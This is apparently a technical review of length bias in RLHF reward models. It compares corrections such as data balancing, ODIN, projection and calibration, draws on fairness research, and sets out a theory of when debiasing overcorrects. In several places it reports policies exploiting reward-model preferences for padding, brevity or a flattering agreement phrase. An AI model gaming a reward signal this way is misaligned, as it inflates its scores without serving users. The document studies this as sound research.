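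A further experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers of three Tülu 2 models about 40% longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against ordinary references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Between 68% and 84% of the improvement therefore remained when length was matched, whereas Singhal and colleagues could attribute only 2% to 53% of reward gains to something other than length. The two ranges measure different things, since the first comes from a judge's verdicts and the second from the reward model's own scores, but together they suggest that a policy can improve in ways that barely raise its score from a reward model that favors length.

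Singhal and colleagues also trained policies, with the usual KL penalty, on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. With language models as raters in place of humans, these policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogues. Policies trained on the learned reward models did about equally well, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

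Another result suggests that the judge does not simply count words. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons with an average of 141 tokens, whereas the length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

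### Balancing the data

To balance their datasets, Singhal and colleagues grouped answer pairs by difference in length, in 10-token bins, and discarded surplus pairs from each bin until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. The table compares this with two other changes to the training data and with a rule that always picks the longer answer. The correlations are between length and score among answers to the same prompt.

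| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | Correlation | Technical questions: accuracy | Correlation | Dialogues: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Extra pairs with off-topic answers | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |
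| None (always pick the longer) | 55.7% | – | 59.6% | – | 63.1% | – |

On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.9 points, leaving it less accurate than the word count it was supposed to improve on. The dialogue results show why the whole drop shouldn't be read as the value of length. There, balancing lowered accuracy by 6.9 points but hardly changed the model's correlation with length, so losing its dependence on length can't explain that drop.

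Some of the loss probably comes from the smaller and different training set. In the third row, the researchers kept about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model was least confident. Accuracy fell by 2.7 to 10.5 points, although on WebGPT the correlation with length was almost as high as before. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot for reasons unrelated to independence. But these pairs were unusually hard, so we can't use this row to estimate how much accuracy would fall if pairs were discarded at random.

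The fourth row shows the best result in the table. The researchers added pairs in which a prompt's own rejected answer beats an answer that raters had chosen for a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length and raised accuracy by one point. The extra pairs teach the model that an answer has to address the question. They may also weaken the preference for length, because chosen answers tend to be longer and a chosen answer always loses in these pairs. This method adds information about quality as well as reducing the model's reliance on length, whereas balancing adds no such information.

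### Balancing and ODIN on the same data

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a different language model, Vicuna-7B, and compared it with *ODIN*, which discards a separate length head after training. The paper split the test pairs by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where annotators chose the longer answer | Errors where they chose the shorter |
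|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |

Both corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where annotators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and conclude that the methods suppress a legitimate preference. Their own method, which lets the credit for length vary with the prompt, reached 63.2% accuracy. But the pairs are grouped by which answer annotators chose, not by what the prompt required. Any model that stops favouring length will make more errors in this group and fewer in the other, whether or not the longer answers were better.

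Balancing raised the error rate by 24.9 points where the longer answer won and lowered it by 27.0 points where the shorter one won. Overall accuracy fell only because the first group is larger. *ODIN* raised the error rate by 25.6 points in the first group and lowered it by 25.1 in the second, so its accuracy would fall slightly even if the two groups were weighted equally.

The size of the loss varies a great deal between settings:

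- With Llama 3 8B as the base model, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.0% with balancing and 60.2% with *ODIN*.
- With Vicuna-13B, it fell from 63.3% to 57.6% and 58.7%. *ODIN* lost 4.6 points here although it only reduced the correlation with length from 0.27 to 0.23.
- On technical questions, a test outside the WebGPT data, it fell from 60.7% to 54.2% and 54.4%.
- On a set of dialogues, also outside WebGPT, it went from 63.4% to 63.3% and 63.1%, while the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.32 and 0.23.

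In the dialogue result, the correlation with length fell by at least half from 0.66, while accuracy stayed within half a point. This suggests that removing length doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the two-variable model, accuracy barely changes when the deserved and undeserved weights are near the threshold, because the effects of losing information and removing bias roughly cancel.

### What the policies did

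Bu and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward model. The policy trained on the standard reward model gave answers averaging 261 tokens, and they had GPT-4o compare the other policies' answers with these.

| Policy | Average tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Trained on balanced model | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Trained on ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |

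The balanced reward model was more accurate than *ODIN* on held-out pairs, but the policy trained with it was clearly worse. That policy's answers became much shorter than the starting model's, which suggests that optimization exploited a preference for brevity in the reward model. *ODIN* had a similar correlation with length on the test pairs, but training with it didn't shorten answers in this way, so neither accuracy nor correlation with length would have predicted the difference.

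The *ODIN* policy nearly matched the standard one with answers a fifth shorter. On prompts where annotators had chosen the longer answer, it won 26% and lost 40%. Where they had chosen the shorter one, it won 30% and lost 22%. These results are again split by annotators' choices, but they are more informative than the reward model's error rates because GPT-4o judged newly written answers without seeing the annotators' choices. They suggest that some prompts call for longer answers, or at least that GPT-4o and the annotators agree on which ones do.

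Singhal and colleagues found a case where accuracy and policy quality moved in opposite directions. On technical questions, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.1 points, but the resulting policy beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons, with answers of 148 tokens compared with 257. If the simulated raters favour length, that bias worked against the balanced policy. However, the standard policy's answers were close to the maximum length, so some may have been cut off, which could explain why it lost. On dialogues, the balanced policy won only 44% of comparisons.

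### Correct answers that lose because they are long

The experiments so far compare models with and without a correction. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, one older and four recent, on padded maths solutions. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt every problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt, similar in length on average, and had Llama write a verbose version of the correct one. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The last column shows the result for the verbose solutions after the researchers projected the verbosity direction out of the reward model's hidden state.

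| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Difference | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 69.8% |

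All four recent models penalize verbosity, the AllenAI model most strongly. It scores the correct solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution is concise, but barely more often than chance when the same solution is padded. A reward model can reasonably score a concise solution above a verbose version of it, but scoring a wrong solution above a verbose correct one is an error if the user wants the right answer.

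These models have a reversed bias, in which a negative weight on verbosity outweighs the information they still have about correctness. The projection only removes a component from the hidden state and can't add knowledge of arithmetic, yet it restored 19 of the 25 points the AllenAI model had lost and more than two thirds of the loss in the two Skywork-Qwen models. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point in all four recent models. Skywork-Llama-8B is the exception, since its gain of 2.1 points wasn't statistically significant.

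DeBERTa is the opposite case. It can't distinguish concise correct solutions from incorrect ones at all, although its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions looks like the best or second-best result in the table. Once the projection removes verbosity, its accuracy drops to just below chance. All of its apparent skill came from length, so the correction had no knowledge of correctness to uncover.

A developer can fix a reversed bias by giving back some credit for length, but adjusting the length weight won't recover a quality feature that training has erased. A reversed bias can also cause fewer ranking errors than full independence from length. In the two-variable model with $g = 0.5$, a score with a mildly reversed bias ($d = -0.2$) misranks 6.1% of pairs, while a fully independent score misranks 16.7%.

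The same model explains why the four recent reward models still give longer answers higher scores overall on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, despite their results on the maths test. The maths test changes length while holding correctness fixed, so it mostly measures $d$. A correlation across varied answers reflects the total weight $g + d$, which is 0.3 in the example and produces a correlation of 0.33. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might conclude that the reward model still favours length too much and push $d$ further below zero.

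The experiment can't prove that developers' curation of training data against verbosity caused the reversal, although that is the obvious explanation, because it doesn't include versions of the recent models trained without that curation. Extra length also adds little to answers in school maths, so a penalty of the same size could do more harm in other domains.

The projection lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model, which gained most on verbose maths, lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe the results as statistically no worse than the baseline, but they allowed a margin of five points, which is wide compared with these losses.

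### Corrections that cost little or helped

The most extensive favourable result comes from Huang and colleagues, whose method subtracts the average score at each length. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. This gain means that length bias was reducing accuracy on this benchmark more than the credit longer answers deserved was increasing it, which is plausible for reward models that strongly prefer length. Some of the 33 models may still have lost accuracy, and the method fits its curve of average scores to the test answers themselves, which adapts it to the benchmark's mix of lengths.

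Fein and colleagues retested the method on best-of-64 selection, fitting the curve on one set of prompts and applying it to another. On maths problems, average accuracy over five reward models fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of this drop came from the AllenAI model, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Among answers to the same question, that model's scores had almost no correlation with length before the correction (0.03), but the global curve introduced a length preference, raising the correlation to 0.15. On AlpacaEval prompts, the corrected choices won 49.7% of length-controlled comparisons with the original choices, so on average the correction made no real difference.

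Projection did better in the same test, averaging 62.8% on maths, but nearly all the improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Removing length mainly helps models that depend heavily on it.

In Wang and colleagues' length experiment, heavier independence penalties moved shorter answers toward the top of a ranking of 50, which shows that the penalty works on length. A shorter answer at the top is an improvement only if it is at least as good as the one it replaced, and we can't tell that from the ordering by length.

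Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report better policies after reducing length bias in reward models. Their method penalizes a reward model when a small classifier can predict from the model's hidden states which of two answers is longer. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the policy trained on the debiased reward model averaged 66.2 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, against 62.8 for the baseline. Another language model preferred the debiased policy's answers to the baseline's in 54.3% of direct comparisons, and they were shorter, at 679 tokens against 754.

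About three quarters of the total gain comes from one test, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. Four of the five other reward models in the comparison produced policies that scored between 47 and 52 on it, so the baseline score was unusually low. Without TriviaQA, the average gain is 0.9 points. A second starting model gained 3.6 points, spread more evenly over the tests, so the improvement doesn't depend on TriviaQA alone.

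The method only slightly reduced the reward model's dependence on length. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 with standard training and 0.468 with the new method, so 77% of the shared variance remained. The experiment is good evidence that a light correction needn't damage a policy and may help it. It doesn't show how much harm complete independence would do, because the model's scores still depended heavily on length.

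A cruder correction in the same study, which subtracted 0.001 points per token from the reward during training, reduced accuracy on some tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.0% on GSM8K and from 70.1% to 60.4% on a coding test. Correct maths solutions and programs need a certain number of tokens, and a flat penalty per token applies to those as much as to padding. The nine-test average fell by only 1.5 points because two other tests improved, and with the second starting model it rose by 0.9 points.

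### When the test labels share the bias

Most of the accuracy figures above measure agreement with held-out choices from the same kind of raters who labelled the training data, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the raters' bias. Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 widely used preference datasets.

The error rates that Bu and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Let $s$ be the share of WebGPT pairs in which the longer answer really is better. If the error rates in each group stay the same when the labels are corrected, the true error rates are

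$$\text{standard: } 0.195\,s + 0.642\,(1-s), \qquad \text{balanced: } 0.443\,s + 0.372\,(1-s).$$

The two are equal at $s = 0.52$. Singhal and colleagues report that raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs. If habit explains more than about four of those percentage points, the balanced model predicts quality better, even though its measured accuracy is three points lower. For *ODIN* the break-even point is 49.5%, so it does better only if longer answers are worse more often than they are better. The assumption behind this is generous, because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where all the models do badly. Still, the margin is narrow enough that the reported drop for balancing doesn't show whether there was a net loss of quality information.

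Biased labels can't excuse every poor result. Suppose that longer WebGPT answers are really better in exactly half of the pairs, and that raters' only mistake is choosing the longer answer too often. Then 5.7% of the labels are wrong. A model whose errors are unrelated to length and whose measured accuracy is $m$ has a true accuracy of

$$\frac{m - 0.057}{1 - 2 \times 0.057}.$$

For the balanced model of Singhal and colleagues, with $m = 52.6\%$, this gives 52.9%. The bias may have inflated the standard model's 61.5%, but the balanced model's accuracy was still close to chance. Bu and colleagues reached 59.1% by balancing the same dataset, so the earlier result probably depended a good deal on the particular model and training run.

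Labels can also favour shorter answers. In the data that Li and colleagues used for training, chosen examples average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompt. On a test set with the same tendency, a reward model that overcorrects and penalizes length would look more accurate. Their standard reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length, which they attribute to a spurious heuristic. The correlation could also come from differences between prompts, or from longer answers on the benchmark being better.

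Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the win rates of GPT-4's detailed and concise answers differed by 50.8 points when people judged them and by 49.9 when GPT-4 did. If the human ratings gave length too much weight, GPT-4's ratings did too, by nearly the same amount.

Maths problems avoid these difficulties because anyone can check the final answer, but they are a poor place to look for lost quality signal. Among 64 answers to the same GSM8K question, the scores of the four recent reward models had correlations with length between −0.02 and 0.03. These models are fairly good at picking correct answers, so length is evidently only weakly related to correctness on these problems, and removing its influence would remove almost no quality signal.

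## Results for topic, flattery and group membership

Length is a difficult test case for independence penalties because it carries some information about quality and nobody knows how much. Wang and colleagues also applied their penalty to the topic of a review, a flattering phrase and demographic groups. For topic and flattery, they altered the data to link the attribute to the right answer. For demographic groups, designers have ethical reasons to ignore the attribute whether or not it predicts anything.

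### Topic and sentiment in reviews

The topic experiment builds on *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT label reviews by topic and chose common topics that shouldn't affect whether a review is positive, such as food in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews. They then deleted reviews until every remaining one that mentioned the topic had the same sentiment. That sentiment was positive for most topics, but negative for service in Yelp reviews and size in Amazon shoe reviews. Wang and colleagues say they follow this procedure, but they describe the reverse filter, in which every positive Yelp review mentions food.

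Each prompt contains a review and asks whether it is negative or positive. The chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the wrong one. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without the penalty, used each to train a policy, and measured how well the policy classified reviews with and without the topic.

They also measured topic bias, which is the change in accuracy on positive reviews when the topic is mentioned, minus the change on negative reviews. If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews by 5 points and lowers it on negative ones by 10, the bias is 15. A positive value means the topic pushes the policy toward answering "positive". The table averages the results over three topics per dataset and ignores the sign of the bias.

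| Reviews | Penalty | Accuracy, topic present | Accuracy, topic absent | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 70.1% | 69.0% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Unconditional | 97.7% | 97.2% | 3.8 |
| IMDB | None | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 57.6% | 60.6% | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Unconditional | 88.0% | 87.9% | 11.7 |
| Amazon | None | 67.0% | 59.5% | 9.9 |
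| Amazon | Conditional | 82.4% | 84.2% | 1.8 |
| Amazon | Unconditional | 65.3% | 58.3% | 2.3 |

Both penalties reduced the bias for all nine topics. Both also greatly increased accuracy on Yelp, but only the conditional penalty increased it on Amazon. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy to a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

### The drop in accuracy on IMDB

The independence constraint doesn't require any loss of quality signal on IMDB, although the result looks like one. Each review appears once with the right label and once with the wrong one, so half of the answers are correct whether or not the review mentions the topic. A reward model that gave every correct label a 1 and every wrong label a 0 would satisfy both penalties exactly.

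The drop was also almost as large for reviews that don't mention the topic (14 points) as for those that do (16 points). This suggests that training went wrong more generally.

Wang and colleagues' baseline is also surprisingly weak. Their policy reached only 74% accuracy without a penalty, while Llama 2 7B, an older model, reached about 96% to 98% when Zhou and colleagues trained it directly on their own filtered IMDB reviews. Topic bias is unlikely to explain most of this gap because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it raises accuracy on one sentiment and lowers it on the other, and the two effects often cancel. The same doubt applies to the gains on Yelp, where the penalties raised accuracy to 98%, about what Zhou and colleagues achieved without a penalty.

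The unpenalized policy leaned toward answering "negative", with biases of −20.9 for acting and −10.2 for style. This direction is puzzling because, in the data that Zhou and colleagues filtered, every review that mentions acting or shoe style is positive, which should push a policy toward answering "positive".

The penalty weight may have caused the IMDB drop, since the conditional weight was three times as high there as on the other two datasets. Noise in the penalty may also have caused it, because batches of 64 split across eight processors would leave few answers in each group. The cause remains unknown because the published table has only one result per setting and doesn't show the variation between training runs.

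The experiment also doesn't test which independence condition the causal graph implies. For the case where a reviewer's opinion causes the text, Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that holds sentiment fixed. Wang and colleagues instead hold fixed whether an answer is chosen or rejected, and the chosen and rejected groups each contain both positive and negative reviews.

The lower bias on IMDB is weak evidence of success when accuracy is so low, because a policy that answers "positive" to every review has zero bias. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, similarly warns that a model can look fair because it is equally weak for every group. An adversarial fairness method in that study scored 9.36 on a measure of clinical quality, compared with 34.32 for the paper's own method.

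### A phrase of agreement

For the flattery experiment, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and adds that they aren't sure. They put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer with 80% probability and before the rejected answer with 20% probability. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This share was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

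The conditional penalty is the right one for this dataset, because the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was correct. In the training data, 80% of answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it, so the phrase carries information about quality even if it contributes nothing to it. A reward model that scores only correctness therefore satisfies conditional independence but violates marginal independence. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that if a score were marginally independent of the phrase, its error rates on answers with and without the phrase would add up to at least 60%.

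Requiring the phrase in all 50 answers may make the reduction look larger than it was. If every answer had the same probability of containing the phrase, a share of 19.78% would mean it appeared in 96.8% of answers, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. The true reduction could be much larger if the phrase nearly always appears on some prompts and rarely on others, but we can't tell from the published figures.

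The phrase is also true in all of these conversations, since the user always suggests the correct answer. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the policy's answers stayed correct. Outside this experiment, agreement is helpful when the user is right and harmful when the user is wrong, so penalizing agreement in general would remove quality signal.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, provide a better test because they measured accuracy. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer predicted which answer was chosen.

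| Reward model | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained without the phrase | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Standard, trained with the phrase | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty, trained with the phrase | 67.1% | 57.9% |

The penalty restored about 70% of the lost accuracy on both kinds of test data. This is good evidence that independence penalties work when the attribute is unrelated to quality and its link to the label disappears after training.

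### Demographic groups

Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 examples that mention age, gender or race from a public dataset of human preferences. They sorted the examples into 60 demographic groups and penalized differences in score between the groups. They then had the policies make hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and estimated how strongly each demographic attribute affected the decisions.

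When the prompt stated the person's race and gender, the average effect was small and fell from 0.018 to 0.009 with either penalty. When the prompt implied them only through the person's name, the average effect fell from 0.224 to 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. But some effects grew, including the effect of gender in the prompts with names, which rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty.

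The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers to 1,000 ordinary requests and report little loss of quality. But this comparison mostly leaves out decisions in which a demographic attribute is relevant, and those are where a loss is likely. One of the test questions is whether to prioritize a patient of a given age, race and gender for a kidney transplant, and age may well affect how much the patient would benefit.

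### Clinical risk prediction

Research on medical prediction shows more directly what happens when group membership does predict the outcome. The main study, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), used hospital records of 198,644 patients from Stanford, records of 26,170 intensive-care patients from Boston, and insurance claims covering about 8 million patients. Its neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute, where the attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age.

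Many outcomes differed greatly between groups. In the Stanford data, 4.0% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A marginally independent model could not reflect this difference.

The researchers tested marginal independence, conditional independence given the outcome, and independence only among patients who had the outcome, each at ten penalty weights. They enforced each condition in two ways, with MMD or with a simpler penalty on differences in average prediction.

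The study measured accuracy within each group, mainly by the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. The penalties lowered accuracy within groups almost everywhere. With the two conditional penalties, accuracy fell steadily in nearly every group as the penalty weight increased.

The marginal penalty had more varied effects. It sometimes changed little and occasionally helped. For Black patients, it raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.66 to 0.69.

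Theory helps explain the difference. Predictions can be made marginally independent of the group without changing their order within each group, so any loss within a group must come from the training method. But if predictions are independent of the group given the outcome, the AUROC must be the same in every group.

Without a penalty, the AUROC for readmission ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients in the "Other" category. If the model can't improve for the group on which it performs worst, equalizing accuracy requires lowering it for the others.

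A reward model may distinguish good answers from bad ones more reliably when the answers are short. If so, a penalty that enforces conditional independence from length reduces the model's accuracy on short answers, even if length and quality are unrelated.

Pfohl and colleagues caution that methods that impose fairness as a strict constraint might lose less accuracy than methods that add a penalty to the loss. They also warn that a recorded outcome can be a biased substitute for what doctors want to predict. But death in hospital is a much more objective label than a rater's preference, so rater bias can't explain the lower accuracy on that outcome.

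### Later evidence on fairness constraints

Later studies mostly support the finding that these constraints rarely help anyone, but differ on how much the constraints reduce accuracy. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on cardiovascular risk, compared fairness methods by how much patients would benefit from the resulting decisions. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the follow-up concluded that adding fairness to the training objective typically improves neither accuracy nor benefit, and recommended adjusting decision thresholds after training instead.

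Methods that aim to help the worst-served group, instead of equalizing all groups, have not worked much better. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on five hospital prediction tasks in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. With few exceptions, no method outperformed ordinary training for any group of patients. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that developers may need more data or less noisy data to improve predictions for the worst-served groups.

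The same pattern appears in other fields, where researchers call it levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites evidence that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gaps between groups by detecting fewer true cases in every group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that one common method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, met its constraint by lowering performance about equally for everyone.

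The losses are sometimes small. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that performance fell on average across three datasets, but barely changed on one and fell only modestly on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* reports nearly eliminating the gap between groups on census data with a loss of about 1% in accuracy. Because the loss varies, developers have to measure it in each application.

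### Uninformative and impermissible attributes

A designer can have two reasons for making a score independent of an attribute. One is that the attribute may be uninformative, meaning that it doesn't help predict quality once we know the rest of the answer. The phrase that Yang and colleagues inserted is an example. In principle, ignoring such an attribute doesn't reduce accuracy, so if accuracy on true quality falls, something has gone wrong.

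Or the attribute may be impermissible, meaning that law or ethics forbids using it even if it predicts the outcome. Suppose members of one group repay loans less often on average. A bank that uses group membership may predict repayment better, but it denies loans to reliable applicants because of what other people did. Society can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to prevent this. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that lower accuracy may even be the desired result if discrimination had raised the accuracy.

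Length often carries information about quality, and nobody is wronged when a longer answer scores higher because it is more thorough. Designers remove length bias so that the score reflects quality better and policies can't raise it by padding their answers. If the correction makes the selected answers worse, no separate moral benefit makes up for the loss. A developer who wants short answers for other reasons, such as cost or readers' time, can subtract an explicit penalty per word and decide how much quality to give up for brevity.

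Even for group membership, a loss of accuracy isn't always justified, because it may harm the people the rule is meant to protect. *Designing equitable algorithms* considers a model that decides whom to screen for diabetes, a disease whose risk differs between racial and ethnic groups. If the model can't use race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they would be expected to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients receive one that would be expected to do them more harm than good.

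## Telling overcorrection from successful debiasing after optimization

Developers remove length bias to get better answers, so debiasing should be judged by the answers that training or selection produces afterwards. Most tests instead measure accuracy or the remaining correlation with length on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can give identical results for a correction that improves a policy's answers and one that makes them worse.

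### Checking data and optimized answers

Their framework distinguishes two sets of answers. The checking data are the fixed answers, such as those in a benchmark, on which a developer estimates and tests a correction. The optimized answers are those a policy gives after reinforcement learning or those picked by best-of-N selection.

If a developer fits a length term on the checking data and subtracts it, the score's linear dependence on length becomes zero on those data, so finding zero there only confirms that the subtraction was done correctly. The dependence can be different in the optimized answers because the policy favours answers that were rare in the checking data, and features that were unrelated in those data may occur together in the policy's answers.

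Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one that optimizes the original reward and one that optimizes the corrected reward. Both start from the same reference model and use the same KL weight $\beta$. The classification depends on whether average true reward rose or fell, and on whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. If the correction targeted length, that other feature might be stated confidence.

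| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Overcorrection" usually means any debiasing that lowers true quality, but here it excludes cases where another spurious feature also changed. The classification also relies on averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. For example, a policy could become overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones while its average confidence stays the same.

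The outcome can depend on which checking data the developer used to estimate the correction. In one of the paper's simulations, the raters' judgement includes the square of a length-like feature, so the fitted weight on that feature varies with its average in the checking data. Moving that average from 0 to −1.5 changed the fitted weight from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the fitted term lowered true reward by 0.10 in the first case and raised it by 0.14 in the second, although the reward model and reference policy were the same.

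### Four policies that no benchmark can separate

The theorem covers any score a developer could compute from the checking data, including ranking accuracy, correlation with length and even comparisons with the true reward, if someone could supply it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that there are four reference policies for which every such score is identical, although the same correction leads to success with the first, contaminated success with the second, harmful substitution with the third and overcorrection with the fourth.

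The construction uses three features, called length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, and the learned reward is the sum of all three. The correction deletes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the checking data the features are independent standard normal variables, so deleting length looks harmless.

The reference policies also produce normally distributed features with variance 1, but in their answers the features are correlated. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations and $c$ lists the weights in the reward, the optimized policy's average features are

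$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}.$$

Rewarding length therefore also raises every feature that correlates with length. Deleting the length term removes that increase, so each feature's average changes by $-1/\beta$ times its correlation with length. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and assumes that confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
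|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The checking data contain no information about these correlations, so no analysis of them can predict the outcome.

"Substitution" is a poor label for the third row. It implies that the policy has started to exploit confidence instead of length, but confidence fell. Under the definition, any change in another spurious feature, in either direction, counts as substitution, so a welcome side effect can fall in the same category as a new bias.

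The proof also requires the checking data to differ from the reference policy's answers. If the checking answers come from the reference policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each one in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do. This works poorly when optimization is strong, because a few answers receive most of the weight. In the two-variable model with $d = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, 10,000 reweighted answers are equivalent to only about 87 drawn from the optimized policy.

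The theorem shows that scores on fixed data can mislead completely, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 with best-of-N selection and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is evidently useful for telling good reward models from bad ones, but it is less reliable for judging a correction that changes accuracy by a point or two.

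A second theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome by measuring true reward and every other spurious feature on the answers of both optimized policies. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is that the developer needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features. If the list contains only length, confidence and sycophancy, the developer can rule out substitution only among those three.

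### Two length corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues show the gap between the data used for checking and optimized answers in practice, using the best-of-64 test of two length corrections: the fitted-curve calibration of Huang and colleagues and the probe method of Fein and colleagues.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length, which would usually count as a clear success. But it slightly strengthened the average correlation within prompts, which is the one that affects best-of-N selection.

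The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The last two columns show how often the corrected choice beat the original choice in length-controlled comparisons, where 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
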